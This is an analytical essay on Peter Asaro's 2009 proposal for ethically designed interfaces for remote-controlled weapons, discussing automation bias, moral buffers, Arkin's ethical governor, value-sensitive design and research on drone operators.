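# Peter Asaro's "Modeling the Moral User" and the ethical design of interfaces for remote-controlled weapons

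## How an interface shapes a remote operator's decision to use force

Armed drones like those the United States flew over Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan in the 2000s are teleoperated, meaning that people control them from a distance. A crew on the ground steers the aircraft and fires its missiles using a screen and a set of controls. Together these make up the interface, and the crew learns most of what it knows about a target through it.

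In 2009 the philosopher Peter Asaro published "Modeling the Moral User: Designing Ethical Interfaces for Tele-Operation" in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (volume 28, issue 1, pages 20 to 24). The article is about what it would mean to design a remote-controlled weapon ethically. Asaro, then at Rutgers University's Center for Cultural Analysis, has degrees in philosophy and computer science and has chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

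An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. A system with a human in the loop cannot use force until a person decides that it should. Decision support software sorts information or recommends an action to a person, who then decides. A teleoperated, or remote-controlled, weapon may well contain such software, so the person who decides whether to fire may rely on it for much of the observation.

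When Asaro was writing, most public argument about military robots concerned autonomy, although the machines in service were mostly teleoperated. In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, an interview published in 2010, he argued that critics could question the morality of military robots without treating autonomy as a great leap, because teleoperation already raised enough questions. In *Modeling the moral user*, Asaro (2009) starts from the premise that anyone who designs a safety-critical system that relies on human decisions also affects its users' ethical decisions, and a teleoperated weapon is such a system. He proposed that designers should find out how operators reason morally and build the interface to help them do it.

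The premise matters only if an interface can change what a competent, well-meaning person decides. Much of the argument that it can comes from Mary Cummings, a former US Navy combat pilot who later taught interface design at MIT. Asaro described her approach as similar to his own.

### What the screen leaves out

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but it was climbing. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, blames the display, which did not show the rate at which a target's altitude was changing. To tell whether the aircraft was rising or falling, a controller had to compare readings from different moments and calculate the change in his head or on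 a scratch pad during a battle.

The official inquiry complicates this account. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty noted that the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The operators' individual consoles could, and the ship's recordings had the altitude rising steadily, to 12,950 feet when the first missile left the launcher. Several crew members nevertheless remembered about 7,800 feet, or a descent. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, observed that the captain's principal adviser on air defence needed only a quick look at the console in front of him to catch the error. The adviser relied on what his colleagues were shouting. (Cummings also has the airliner flying away from the ship, when it was climbing on a course towards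 it.)

Fogarty attributed much of what happened to stress. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under pressure unconsciously distort data to fit a story they already believe. Fogarty concluded that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

Stress may explain why the crew misread a correct number, but the interface helped give them the false idea that the airliner was an F-14. A separate device on the ship read the identification signals that aircraft transmit, and its listening zone did not move with the aircraft an operator had selected on the screen. The operator left the zone near Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared, for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The device then picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian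 F-14s, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to make the zone follow the selected aircraft, and to reconsider the large screens so that they could show altitude.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last of them may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one item would have determined the captain's decision, because the captain had under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Crowe still wanted the large screen to show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and he recommended more "human engineering" so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest.

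Like a drone crew, the people on the *Vincennes* who decided to fire could not see the aircraft and had to judge it from symbols, numbers and one another's voices. But the *Vincennes* was not a teleoperated weapon. Its crew was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and had reason to fear for the ship, while a drone crew is not in the same danger.

### Ten seconds and a recommendation

A display can also determine how a person can disagree with a machine. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Cummings, who misdates the events to 2004, reports that the displays were confusing and often incorrect and that operators had ten seconds to veto a computer solution. Engineers call this management by exception, meaning that the computer's solution stands unless somebody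 objects. An operator with only a veto is not in the loop in the sense defined above, because the system does not wait for a decision.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in that phase of the war. This matches Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, which lists nine Iraqi missiles apparently shot down alongside the two friendly aircraft, or two mistakes in eleven. The interface was only part of the problem. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained for twelve years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Having ten seconds to veto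 an engagement is a weak safeguard even when the operator is an expert, and a weaker one when the operator is out of practice.

More time might have helped less than one would hope, because people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested it with a simulated flight task. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid was good but fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right.

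In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, the students who had it followed the directive about 65 per cent of the time.

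Cummings summarises the second result by saying that 39 of 40 subjects committed such errors and "almost always followed" the wrong directives. The count is fair, since only one student resisted every time, but "almost always" is too strong. On average the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and in Skitka's distribution, which covers 39 students, nine followed all six and ten followed two or fewer. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, against 84 for those without it. A designer who removed the aid would therefore get more mistakes in total but fewer in which a person acts on a false alarm, which with a weapon may kill somebody.

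Experienced pilots seem to have the same problem as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which airline-style displays gave pilots a false engine fire warning. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

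In a follow-up with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, Skitka found that the obvious remedies for automation bias failed. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen, the easiest fix for an interface designer, made no difference. Neither did adding a second crew member or telling participants that they must check each directive. Training that explained automation bias did help. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But it had no effect on how often participants missed events that the aid failed to announce.

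Cummings reports a more encouraging study by the same research group, in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds. She also suggests that designers involve few people in each decision so that responsibility is not diffused among them. Pairs did neither better nor worse than individuals in the follow-up, which therefore does not support that suggestion. She also advises automating less, which raises the operator's workload but keeps the operator engaged in the decision.

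Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" also followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). They answered the question after the task, so some may have been excusing errors they suspected they had made, but the link is still suggestive.

### The moral buffer

Cummings thinks the problem in the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases goes deeper than usability, although the systems' engineers could treat both as usability failures. An interface may give its user correct information and still weaken the user's sense of having done something to another person. She calls this effect a moral buffer, and had written about it in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), which appeared in the same magazine as Asaro's article. She describes the buffer as building up from several kinds of distance.

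Cummings begins with physical distance, relying on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist who argues that soldiers resist killing most strongly at arm's length and least at the range of bombers and artillery. Grossman found significant instances of soldiers refusing to kill hand to hand and virtually none of soldiers refusing to fire from far away. This is an observation about war in general, and bomber crews differ from infantry in many ways besides distance. For a controlled comparison, Cummings turns to the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the early 1960s.

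Milgram told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner" who made mistakes on a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. By Cummings's account, 70 per cent of the volunteers refused when they could see the learner, but only 35 per cent refused when the learner was remote and out of contact. The 70 per cent figure may come from a harsher condition, in which the volunteer had to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate. If so, the contrast overstates the effect of sight alone. Later work does little to settle this. Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication found obedience only somewhat below Milgram's level, but it kept the learner in another room throughout and so did not retest the effect of distance.

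Distance from the victim probably affects a weapons crew in the same direction as it affected Milgram's volunteers, for the reason Milgram gave. A bombardier knows that the bombs cause suffering, but the knowledge arouses no feeling. The size of the effect may not carry over. Milgram's volunteers were untrained civilians, alone with an experimenter who pressed them to continue. A military crew has training, rules of engagement and a chain of command, and it attacks people whom it believes to be enemies. Cummings herself points out that many users of these interfaces will be commanders with their own authority, not subordinates following orders. A drone crew also watches its target through a camera, whereas Milgram's remote volunteers could not see their victim.

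Emotional distance is different from physical distance. Grossman lists several ways soldiers acquire it, including racial and cultural difference and a feeling of moral superiority. The one relevant to interface designers is mechanical distance, which comes from seeing the person being killed through a video screen or a thermal sight. Cummings accepts that soldiers, like police officers and doctors, need some detachment to do their jobs, but she objects to technology that makes killing more palatable.

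The last layer is the user's belief that the computer is the one acting. This is more likely when a system does a lot on its own and gives little feedback. Airline pilots using such systems ask of their flight computer, "Why did it do that?" In one study that Cummings cites, 29 computer science students, who presumably understood computers better than most people, held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Her clearest example is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment is futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but if its advice is usually right, an overworked doctor may come to follow it as a rule and then feel that the computer made the decision to end life support. Automation bias thus strengthens the moral buffer, because habitually accepting the recommendation makes it easier to disown the result.

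Small choices on the screen can add to the effect. Cummings shows a military planning tool whose help feature is a happy cartoon dog, though its users were planning missions that would cause certain death. She rejects stress relief as a defence of the dog, arguing that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to help planners who are already under enough stress. She offers no experiment comparing planners with and without the dog, so the example illustrates the idea without measuring the effect.

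Cummings's practical worry is about weapons that a commander can redirect in flight. Older cruise missiles needed months of planning, and nobody could change their course after launch. An operator can retarget newer ones in minutes, and Cummings fears that a commander who sees the computer as responsible will do so without the deliberation that the slower weapons required.

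## Choosing where ethics enters the system

Cummings helped design the interface for the Tactical Tomahawk, a redirectable missile the US Navy was developing. There were no experienced operators to consult. Cummings (2003) used the project to examine the responsibilities of people who design such interfaces.

Asaro's article compares three points at which designers can bring ethics into a weapon system. They can treat moral values as requirements and judge each design by them, as Cummings did. They can put rules into the weapon that block wrongful attacks, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed. Or they can build the interface to help the operator reason better, which is what Asaro wanted.

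### Values as design requirements

Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying the values at stake and testing designs against them. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it in the early 1990s for ordinary computer systems. The case studies in *Value Sensitive Design*, an account of the method for other researchers, are about web-browser cookies, an office display and software for planning land use and transport.

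Boshuijzen-van Burken's (2023) introduction to the method for autonomous weapons describes conceptual, empirical and technical stages, which designers repeat as they learn more. In the conceptual stage, designers ask which values matter, whose values they are and what to do when they conflict. They have to consider people who don't use the system but are affected by it, such as anyone living near a missile's target. In the empirical stage, they study people through interviews, observation or experiments. In the technical stage, they ask how a particular design supports or hinders the values.

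For the Tomahawk, Cummings took human welfare as the core value for weapons engineers, alongside accountability and informed consent. She added two principles from the laws of war: discrimination, which requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids an attack whose harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain.

The main technical question was how much of the retargeting decision to automate. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, too many for a person to check one by one for fuel and the right warhead. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain therefore used software to find the missiles that could reach a new target. They were less sure that the software should recommend one, because a controller might know from an intelligence report that another target would soon appear, and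 the software could not take that into account.

An experiment with 64 students, probably the empirical stage of Cummings's case study, used a paper mock-up to test the effect of a recommendation. Each student chose a missile for a newly discovered target twice, once from a plain table of options and once from a table that ranked the options with shaded circles. For half the students, an intelligence report made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

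With the ranking, students decided faster but no more accurately. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024), which Cummings and Guerlain took as a sign of automation bias. The task may explain part of the difference, since the students with a misleading ranking also had an extra report to weigh. Cummings and Guerlain did not claim to have shown cause and effect, but they left the recommendation out of the next prototype, which would list the usable missiles and leave the choice to the controller.

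Value-sensitive design does not tell designers which values to respect. Boshuijzen-van Burken cites the critics Jacobs and Huldtgren, who argue that designers need an explicit ethical commitment to separate real moral values from whatever the stakeholders happen to prefer. Without one, a design that suits the majority may severely harm a minority. This matters a great deal for weapons, because anyone designing them is unlikely to consult the people they may kill. Boshuijzen-van Burken also considers military secrecy a threat to the method, and notes that most publications about the method stop before the technical stage.

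### A check inside the weapon

Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an ethical governor, a software component between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe how the governor works in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. It receives the proposed action, the robot's sensor data, details of the mission and any outside intelligence. It turns these into simple statements, for example that the target is inside a zone where the mission permits attacks, or that a hospital is nearby. It then compares the statements with a list of constraints written in formal logic. Some are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire.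 The others are obligations to fire, which come only from the rules of engagement.

Arkin's governor evaluates a shot only after the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. It then checks every prohibition and suppresses the shot if any applies. If none does, it still suppresses the shot unless it finds an obligation to fire. The robot may therefore fire only when the rules both allow and require it, whereas a soldier usually needs only permission to fire at an enemy.

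A shot that passes these checks still has to be proportionate. The governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and their property. If even the best option would do more harm than the target's military importance justifies, the robot does not fire. Whenever the governor suppresses a shot, it sends the reason to the robot's planning software and to the human commander.

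By 2009 Arkin's group had a prototype running on a simulated drone. The drone's control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where the mission permitted attacks. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

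The group chose these scenarios and invented the figures for the weapons' effects. More importantly, the simulated drone was told who the enemy were. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would eventually be able to identify enemies, but conceded that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. The prototype therefore showed that software can apply coded rules to facts it is given, which is much easier than getting the facts right in a war.

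Arkin designed the governor for autonomous weapons. Asaro extends it to teleoperated ones, in which the proposed action would come from a person.

### The black-box objection

Asaro objects that both Cummings and Arkin treat values and ethical rules as "black boxes", finished parts that an engineer can install without asking how people reach moral decisions. In his 2010 interview, he said that people facing a real decision look at it from several perspectives, consider the alternatives and then decide what is right in that situation. He gives the example of a gun that will not fire at innocent people, which may not make its owner any more ethical, "just less likely to shoot them". He would rather put the engineering effort into improving the owner's decisions.

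Asaro is right about the owner. But an innocent person in front of the gun is equally safe whether the mechanism or the owner's conscience prevents the shot, and a weapons designer surely owes more to that person than to the owner's character. To show that blocking is the worse choice, Asaro must also rely on his belief that the mechanism will sometimes fail to recognise an innocent person, leaving only the owner's judgement. The dispute then becomes a practical one about which safeguard fails less often and whether having the mechanism makes the owner careless.

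Even a simple mechanism can protect one person while making another less safe. Boshuijzen-van Burken gives the example of pistols with the safety catch built into the trigger. The catch prevents accidental shots, but the shooter no longer has to move a separate lever before firing, so the target loses that moment's delay.

The "black box" objection is unfair as a description of Cummings's work. Asaro says that in her method, engineers brainstorm about ethical problems, set values such as limiting civilian deaths as goals, and compare designs by those values. This leaves out the empirical stage, in which Cummings and Guerlain studied how people decide and changed the design because of what they found. Cummings had also raised the problem of the moral buffer before Asaro's article appeared.

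Part of the objection still stands. The Tomahawk experiment measured speed and correct answers. Its participants were students rather than operators, and they chose which missile to send but never whether to attack. The task did not require them to think about the people being targeted. Asaro wanted to know what part emotion, empathy and stress play in a decision to kill, which Cummings and Guerlain did not study. Cummings's method could easily accommodate that question, however, so his proposal looks more like a demand to improve the empirical stage of value-sensitive design than a rival to it.

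His own approach has a limit too, because operators do not decide everything. Boshuijzen-van Burken cites Merel Ekelhof's study of how F-16 pilots attack targets. Other people collect and analyse the information beforehand, and the pilot largely has to trust their judgement that the attack is lawful. A better cockpit display would do little to correct their mistakes.

### Rules and judgement

The objection fits the governor better, since Arkin did want to code the rules in advance. He defends this by arguing that machines could ultimately behave more humanely in war than soldiers do. A robot can carry more kinds of sensor than a person has senses, process the data faster and draw on a network of other sensors. Arkin and colleagues also point out that abuses happen with drones under direct human control. Asaro expected engineers to add that robots would do better than people under high stress.

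The *Vincennes* case gives this last argument some support, since the ship's computer had the airliner's correct altitude but frightened people misremembered it. The Patriot batteries are evidence against the argument, as Asaro notes, because they were operating in an automatic mode when they mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

Asaro accepts that, for any well-defined case, a programmer who works long enough can probably make a computer do better than a person. But he argues that cases the programmer did not define will keep arising. A robot in a town might have to distinguish someone fearfully defending their family from a member of an organised force, which takes social, cultural and linguistic understanding.

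A defender of the governor could point out that the robot holds fire unless a rule requires it to shoot. This default makes an unfamiliar situation safer only if the software classifies the situation as doubtful. If the robot identifies the frightened householder as a fighter with high confidence, the default doesn't help, because every later check relies on that identification. Holding fire can also lead to deaths when friendly troops or civilians need protection.

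Asaro also replies that rules of engagement can be vague, confusing or even inconsistent, and that somebody has to interpret them. If the robot cannot, its designers build in their own interpretation.

Arkin's funeral scenario is a good example of this, although Asaro does not use it. The legal rule, as recorded in the governor's own data, forbids attacks on cultural property. The coded version is broader and forbids attacks on any identified target *near* a cultural landmark. That prohibition protected the funeral because of where it took place, and would not have applied if the same people had gathered for the same burial in an open field. A person might well think the funeral mattered more than the cemetery.

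Proportionality is even harder to code because it requires comparing civilian lives with military advantage. Asaro doubts that any software could do this satisfactorily. He argues that methods for putting numbers on such values take the numbers from people's preferences rather than working them out independently. The prototype's designers also supplied its numbers themselves, in a table of how much collateral damage each level of military importance would justify.

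These replies are strong objections to letting a governor decide alone, but much weaker ones to using it as an extra check on a human decision, where a wrong refusal need not be final.

### A warning that the operator can override

Asaro says he rather likes the governor. He suggests that in a teleoperated weapon it could predict the consequences of an attack and warn the operator if somebody would wrongly die. The operator would then have to override the warning to fire. For those attacks, Asaro's compromise would reverse the Patriot's default, under which an engagement went ahead unless somebody objected.

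The compromise preserves what is useful in both positions, since software may detect a hospital that a tired operator has forgotten, and the operator may know something that the rules do not cover. The danger is that when an attack produces no warning, an operator used to reliable warnings may take the silence as approval, much as the students in Skitka's study often missed events that their aid failed to flag. Frequent false alarms could instead teach operators to override warnings without reading them. The arrangement needs to be tested, but Asaro offers no test of it.

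Asaro does see a related danger, that people might escape responsibility for killing children because they relied on a safety mechanism meant to prevent it. Arkin's later work offers a partial remedy, a component that disables a robot's weapons after the robot does unexpected harm. Operators may be able to re-enable the weapons, but only if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review. The same condition would suit Asaro's override, though it would not address attacks that triggered no warning.

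A harsher view is that the governor helps justify weapons that should not exist. A government that wants autonomous weapons can point to the ethical software and treat the moral question as solved, even if the software has only worked in simulation. Asaro, who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, comes close to this view when he warns philosophers that others could use their work to justify "some terrible new weapon". He also notes that advocates of lethal robots promised to satisfy just war theory, yet the most frequent use of such machines was in Pakistan, where the United States was not at war.

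The charge that a governor lends cover to a weapon is weak when the weapon is already in service, since a check that stops some wrongful attacks is better than no check. It is much stronger for a weapon that nobody has built, because the promise of a governor may help get it approved. Value-sensitive design is open to the same charge. In 2020, Umbrello and colleagues proposed using the method for lethal autonomous weapons, partly because it might make the public more willing to accept them. They call such a weapon ethical if it follows the laws of war and its rules of engagement. Boshuijzen-van Burken, who discusses their proposal, regards coding those rules as only a first step, because a weapon embodies values before anyone programs the law into it.

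### What became of both ideas

Arkin's group later added an "ethical adaptor", the component that disables weapons. It keeps a running score that the group calls guilt, though they are clear that the robot feels nothing. The score rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted, and it cannot fall during the mission. As the score passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, the most destructive first, until it can only do jobs such as reconnaissance.

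The calculation multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds the results and scales the total by a factor that depends on the mission. In one simulated attack the robot had predicted no civilian harm, but killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The sum was

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

out of a maximum of 100. The two deaths contribute 2 points in themselves, 50 more come from exceeding the civilian casualties that the target's importance allowed, and 25 come from the building. The weight for a friendly casualty is infinite, so a single one would disable every weapon. The factor of 0.75 is for a mission of middling importance, and a more important mission would have a lower one, so that the same deaths would count for less.

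Arkin and colleagues stress that these numbers are arbitrary placeholders, and the adaptor was a proof of concept in simulation. But someone would have to choose real numbers before the adaptor could be used, and Asaro's objection applies fully to that choice. They also thought the governor and adaptor could restrain robots in homes and hospitals, where a refusal to act would often have less serious consequences than in battle.

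Later design researchers have blurred Asaro's distinction between his approach and Cummings's. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020), in an analysis of 43 documents from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, list him among those who have *used* value-sensitive design, apparently with the 2009 article in mind. They connect his work with Cummings's on automation bias and the Tomahawk, and place it in the debate on autonomous weapons, although the article's subtitle is about teleoperation. The abstract gives grounds for this reading, since it opens with "autonomous lethal robotics" before turning to systems that rely on human decisions.

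Boshuijzen-van Burken instead credits Ilse Verdiesen with first suggesting the method for autonomous weapons, in 2017. Verdiesen and her colleagues surveyed Dutch military personnel and civilians and found that blame, trust, harm and human dignity were among the respondents' main concerns. Such surveys can help a designer decide which values to protect, but they do not show how an operator in front of a screen decides whether to fire.

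## Studying operators and designing the display

Asaro proposes to start by studying that operator. In his 2010 interview he said that nobody yet understood very well how people make lethal decisions. He calls the work of finding out "modelling the moral user". He treats moral decisions as a question of how people process information, which an engineer can study.

Put in order, the proposal has five steps:

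1. Identify the ethical problems that operators face.
2. Find out how operators reason about them, including the effects of emotion, empathy and stress.
3. Find out which information helps.
4. Design the interface to supply that information in a usable form.
5. Test whether operators' decisions improve.

The interview covers the first four. The fifth follows from the aim of improving decisions, since a designer has to check whether they have improved. Asaro proposed a research programme but reported no experiment, so the case for it depends on the findings of other people, most of whom were working on something else.

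### Getting operators to talk

The first two steps depend on operators describing their work candidly, which armed forces make difficult. According to *Airmen and unmanned aerial vehicles the danger of generalization*, official security policies prohibit drone crews from discussing the details of what they do, and only a handful of pilots and sensor operators have spoken openly. Those few may not be typical, but their accounts can still point a designer to a problem. Heather Linebaugh, who had worked in the US drone programme, wrote in *The Guardian* in 2013 that the picture was sometimes so pixelated that she wondered whether a supposed weapon was a shovel.

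Rauch and Ansari, in *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, got past some of the reticence by analysing 43 personal diaries by people in the US Air Force's drone programme, interviewing the diarists and visiting a base. Diaries suit a workplace where people hide their feelings, because the diarist is not writing for a superior. Rauch and Ansari describe a "distanciated intimacy", in which crews feel close to the people they watch from thousands of miles away. The diarists were conflicted about whether their work was right, and the Air Force gave them little help with this. People who keep a diary and then hand it to a researcher are probably more reflective than their colleagues. The study is also about how people cope with the job, so it is more useful for understanding their emotions than for deciding what a screen should show.

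Devitt (2023) proposes a more direct method. Human-factors researchers use an interview technique called the critical decision method, which takes a person back through a real decision point by point. Devitt would add questions about responsibility, freedom to decide and ability to decide. For instance, the interviewer would ask operators at which points they felt responsible for the outcome and exactly when they stopped feeling responsible. If several operators lost that feeling at the same screen, a designer would know to examine that screen. Devitt reports no results from operators.

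For the third step, records of past mistakes may be as useful as interviews. Devitt describes work at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, which examined more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and sorted them into twelve pathways, some involving misidentified targets and others collateral damage. It identified four things that software could usefully bring to a crew's attention:

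- civilians who have moved into the area while the crew was concentrating on the target;
- differences between an earlier estimate of collateral damage and the latest images;
- signs that a vehicle is no longer the one that the intelligence described;
- symbols that mark a protected site, which a crew watching in infrared may not see.

All of these are facts about the scene, and none requires the software to make a moral judgement, so they are good candidates for Asaro's kind of interface.

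### What a flag is worth

Asaro names two requirements for a display. If operators have too much information, the system should filter and organise it. If they do not know how much to trust a piece of information, the system should show how and when it was obtained and how reliable it is.

Armed forces have pursued the first requirement with enthusiasm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to perform about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. This gain in efficiency does not show that the twenty made better moral decisions.

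Filtering can also defeat the second requirement, because a system that simplifies the picture may remove the reasons for doubting it. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of teaming people with drone swarms, Longo (2026) recommends, as a working hypothesis, that displays show conflicting data and ambiguous areas rather than blend them into a single score or colour. User-centred design can add to the problem, because Devitt finds that people accept a tool's output more readily when its presentation suits the way they think, whatever the tool's limitations. A display that is pleasant to use therefore needs accurate reliability information more than a clumsy one does.

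The following hypothetical example shows how much the choice of number on the display matters. A drone's camera has 1,000 people in view, of whom 20 are lawful targets. A detector flags 95 per cent of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everybody else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other people | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

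The chance that a flagged person is a lawful target is 19 ÷ 68, or about 28 per cent.

A display reading "95% accurate" would be true, since the detector sorts 950 of the 1,000 people correctly. But an operator looking at a flagged man wants to know how likely he is to be a lawful target, and could easily mistake the 95 per cent for that probability. Only 28 per cent of flagged people are lawful targets. Displaying that figure instead would probably prompt most operators to look for more evidence.

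The better number is also harder to get because it depends on how many lawful targets are in view, which in a real war is usually a guess. If there were 200 instead of 20, the same detector would produce 190 correct flags and 40 false ones, and a flag would be right 83 per cent of the time. An honest display would have to show a range and the source of the estimate. An average can also hide a pattern in the errors. If the detector tends to mistake shovels for rifles, the false flags will fall mostly on farmers, and an operator who knows this can discount them.

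Neither number is enough to determine whether an attack would be justified. Even if the operator were certain that the man was a lawful target, the number would not show who is standing beside him, which the operator needs to know to judge whether the attack would be proportionate. It also would not show whether the attack is necessary to achieve anything of military value.

### Experiments with advice

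Much of what researchers know about such interfaces comes from people who have never operated a weapon. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure people's reliance on AI advice, warns that lay participants and crd-workers are poor substitutes for a system's intended users. About a third of the studies it examined simulated the AI instead of building one. Both limitations apply to an experiment that is otherwise closely relevant to Asaro's proposal.

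Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after checking the data. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video the drone met a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine videos, the available actions always included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

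People with only one action available felt markedly less responsible for a crash than people in the other three groups. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood it less. Two options were enough to prevent this, since the groups with two, four and six did not differ significantly. The people with one option did not hold the system's developer more responsible instead. They made better decisions, but cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve decisions. Participants could always reject every option, even when only one was left, but people in all the groups did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues regard such a refusal as a pseudo-choice, because it could not rescue the drone.

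The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated AI was always right until the last round, so a person given only one option could hardly go wrong. If the system were fallible, the same restriction would stop the person from correcting its mistakes. The drop in felt responsibility is harder to interpret. Participants who had no real choice were correct to feel less responsible, so a designer should not try to restore the feeling without restoring the choice. The participants were also untrained, and they were looking after parcels, so nobody could die. A drone crew might feel responsible for a death even when the system had left them only one option.

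Two other recent experiments used military cadets. In one, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point a target identification task in May 2025. The cadets made a first identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared their results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm and less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging because West Point teaches its students about AI and its risks, which may have helped. But the cadets were volunteers, about 45 per cent of those invited, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the training made the difference.

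Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested a decision that, unlike identifying a target, has no right answer. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (about four million). After their first choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and after their second, the adviser recommended the opposite.

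Thirty cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human (49 per cent against 48). Of those thirty, 28 changed again after the second, and 16 ended where they had started. Every cadet heard the same advice in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. Still, the advice added no new facts and only drew attention to one consideration and then another, as a display does when it puts one figure in large type. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together. Under that recommendation, an interface that shows the value of a target should show the expected civilian deaths beside it.

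### Stress and moral injury in drone crews

Asaro's second step treats stress as being as important as reasoning. He returned to stress in *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing* (2013), where he examined several military studies of drone operators, journalists' accounts, and a short film based on an interview with a drone pilot. He asked how surveillance technology and modern management had together produced new ways of experiencing the work of killing.

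Military research from those years does not settle whether drone crews suffer more than other aviators. In 2012 Chappelle and McDonald reported that 5 per cent of 670 drone pilots were at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), against 1 per cent of 751 pilots of crewed aircraft. In 2013 Otto and Webber counted diagnoses and counselling among 709 drone pilots and found no significant difference from pilots of crewed aircraft. A larger survey by Chappelle and colleagues in 2014 found clinically significant symptoms of PTSD in 4.3 per cent of 1,084 drone operators, near the bottom of the range for troops returning from a battlefield. *Stress among UAV Operators* (2014) found little scientific evidence that drone pilots were either more or less prone to such disorders than other combatants.

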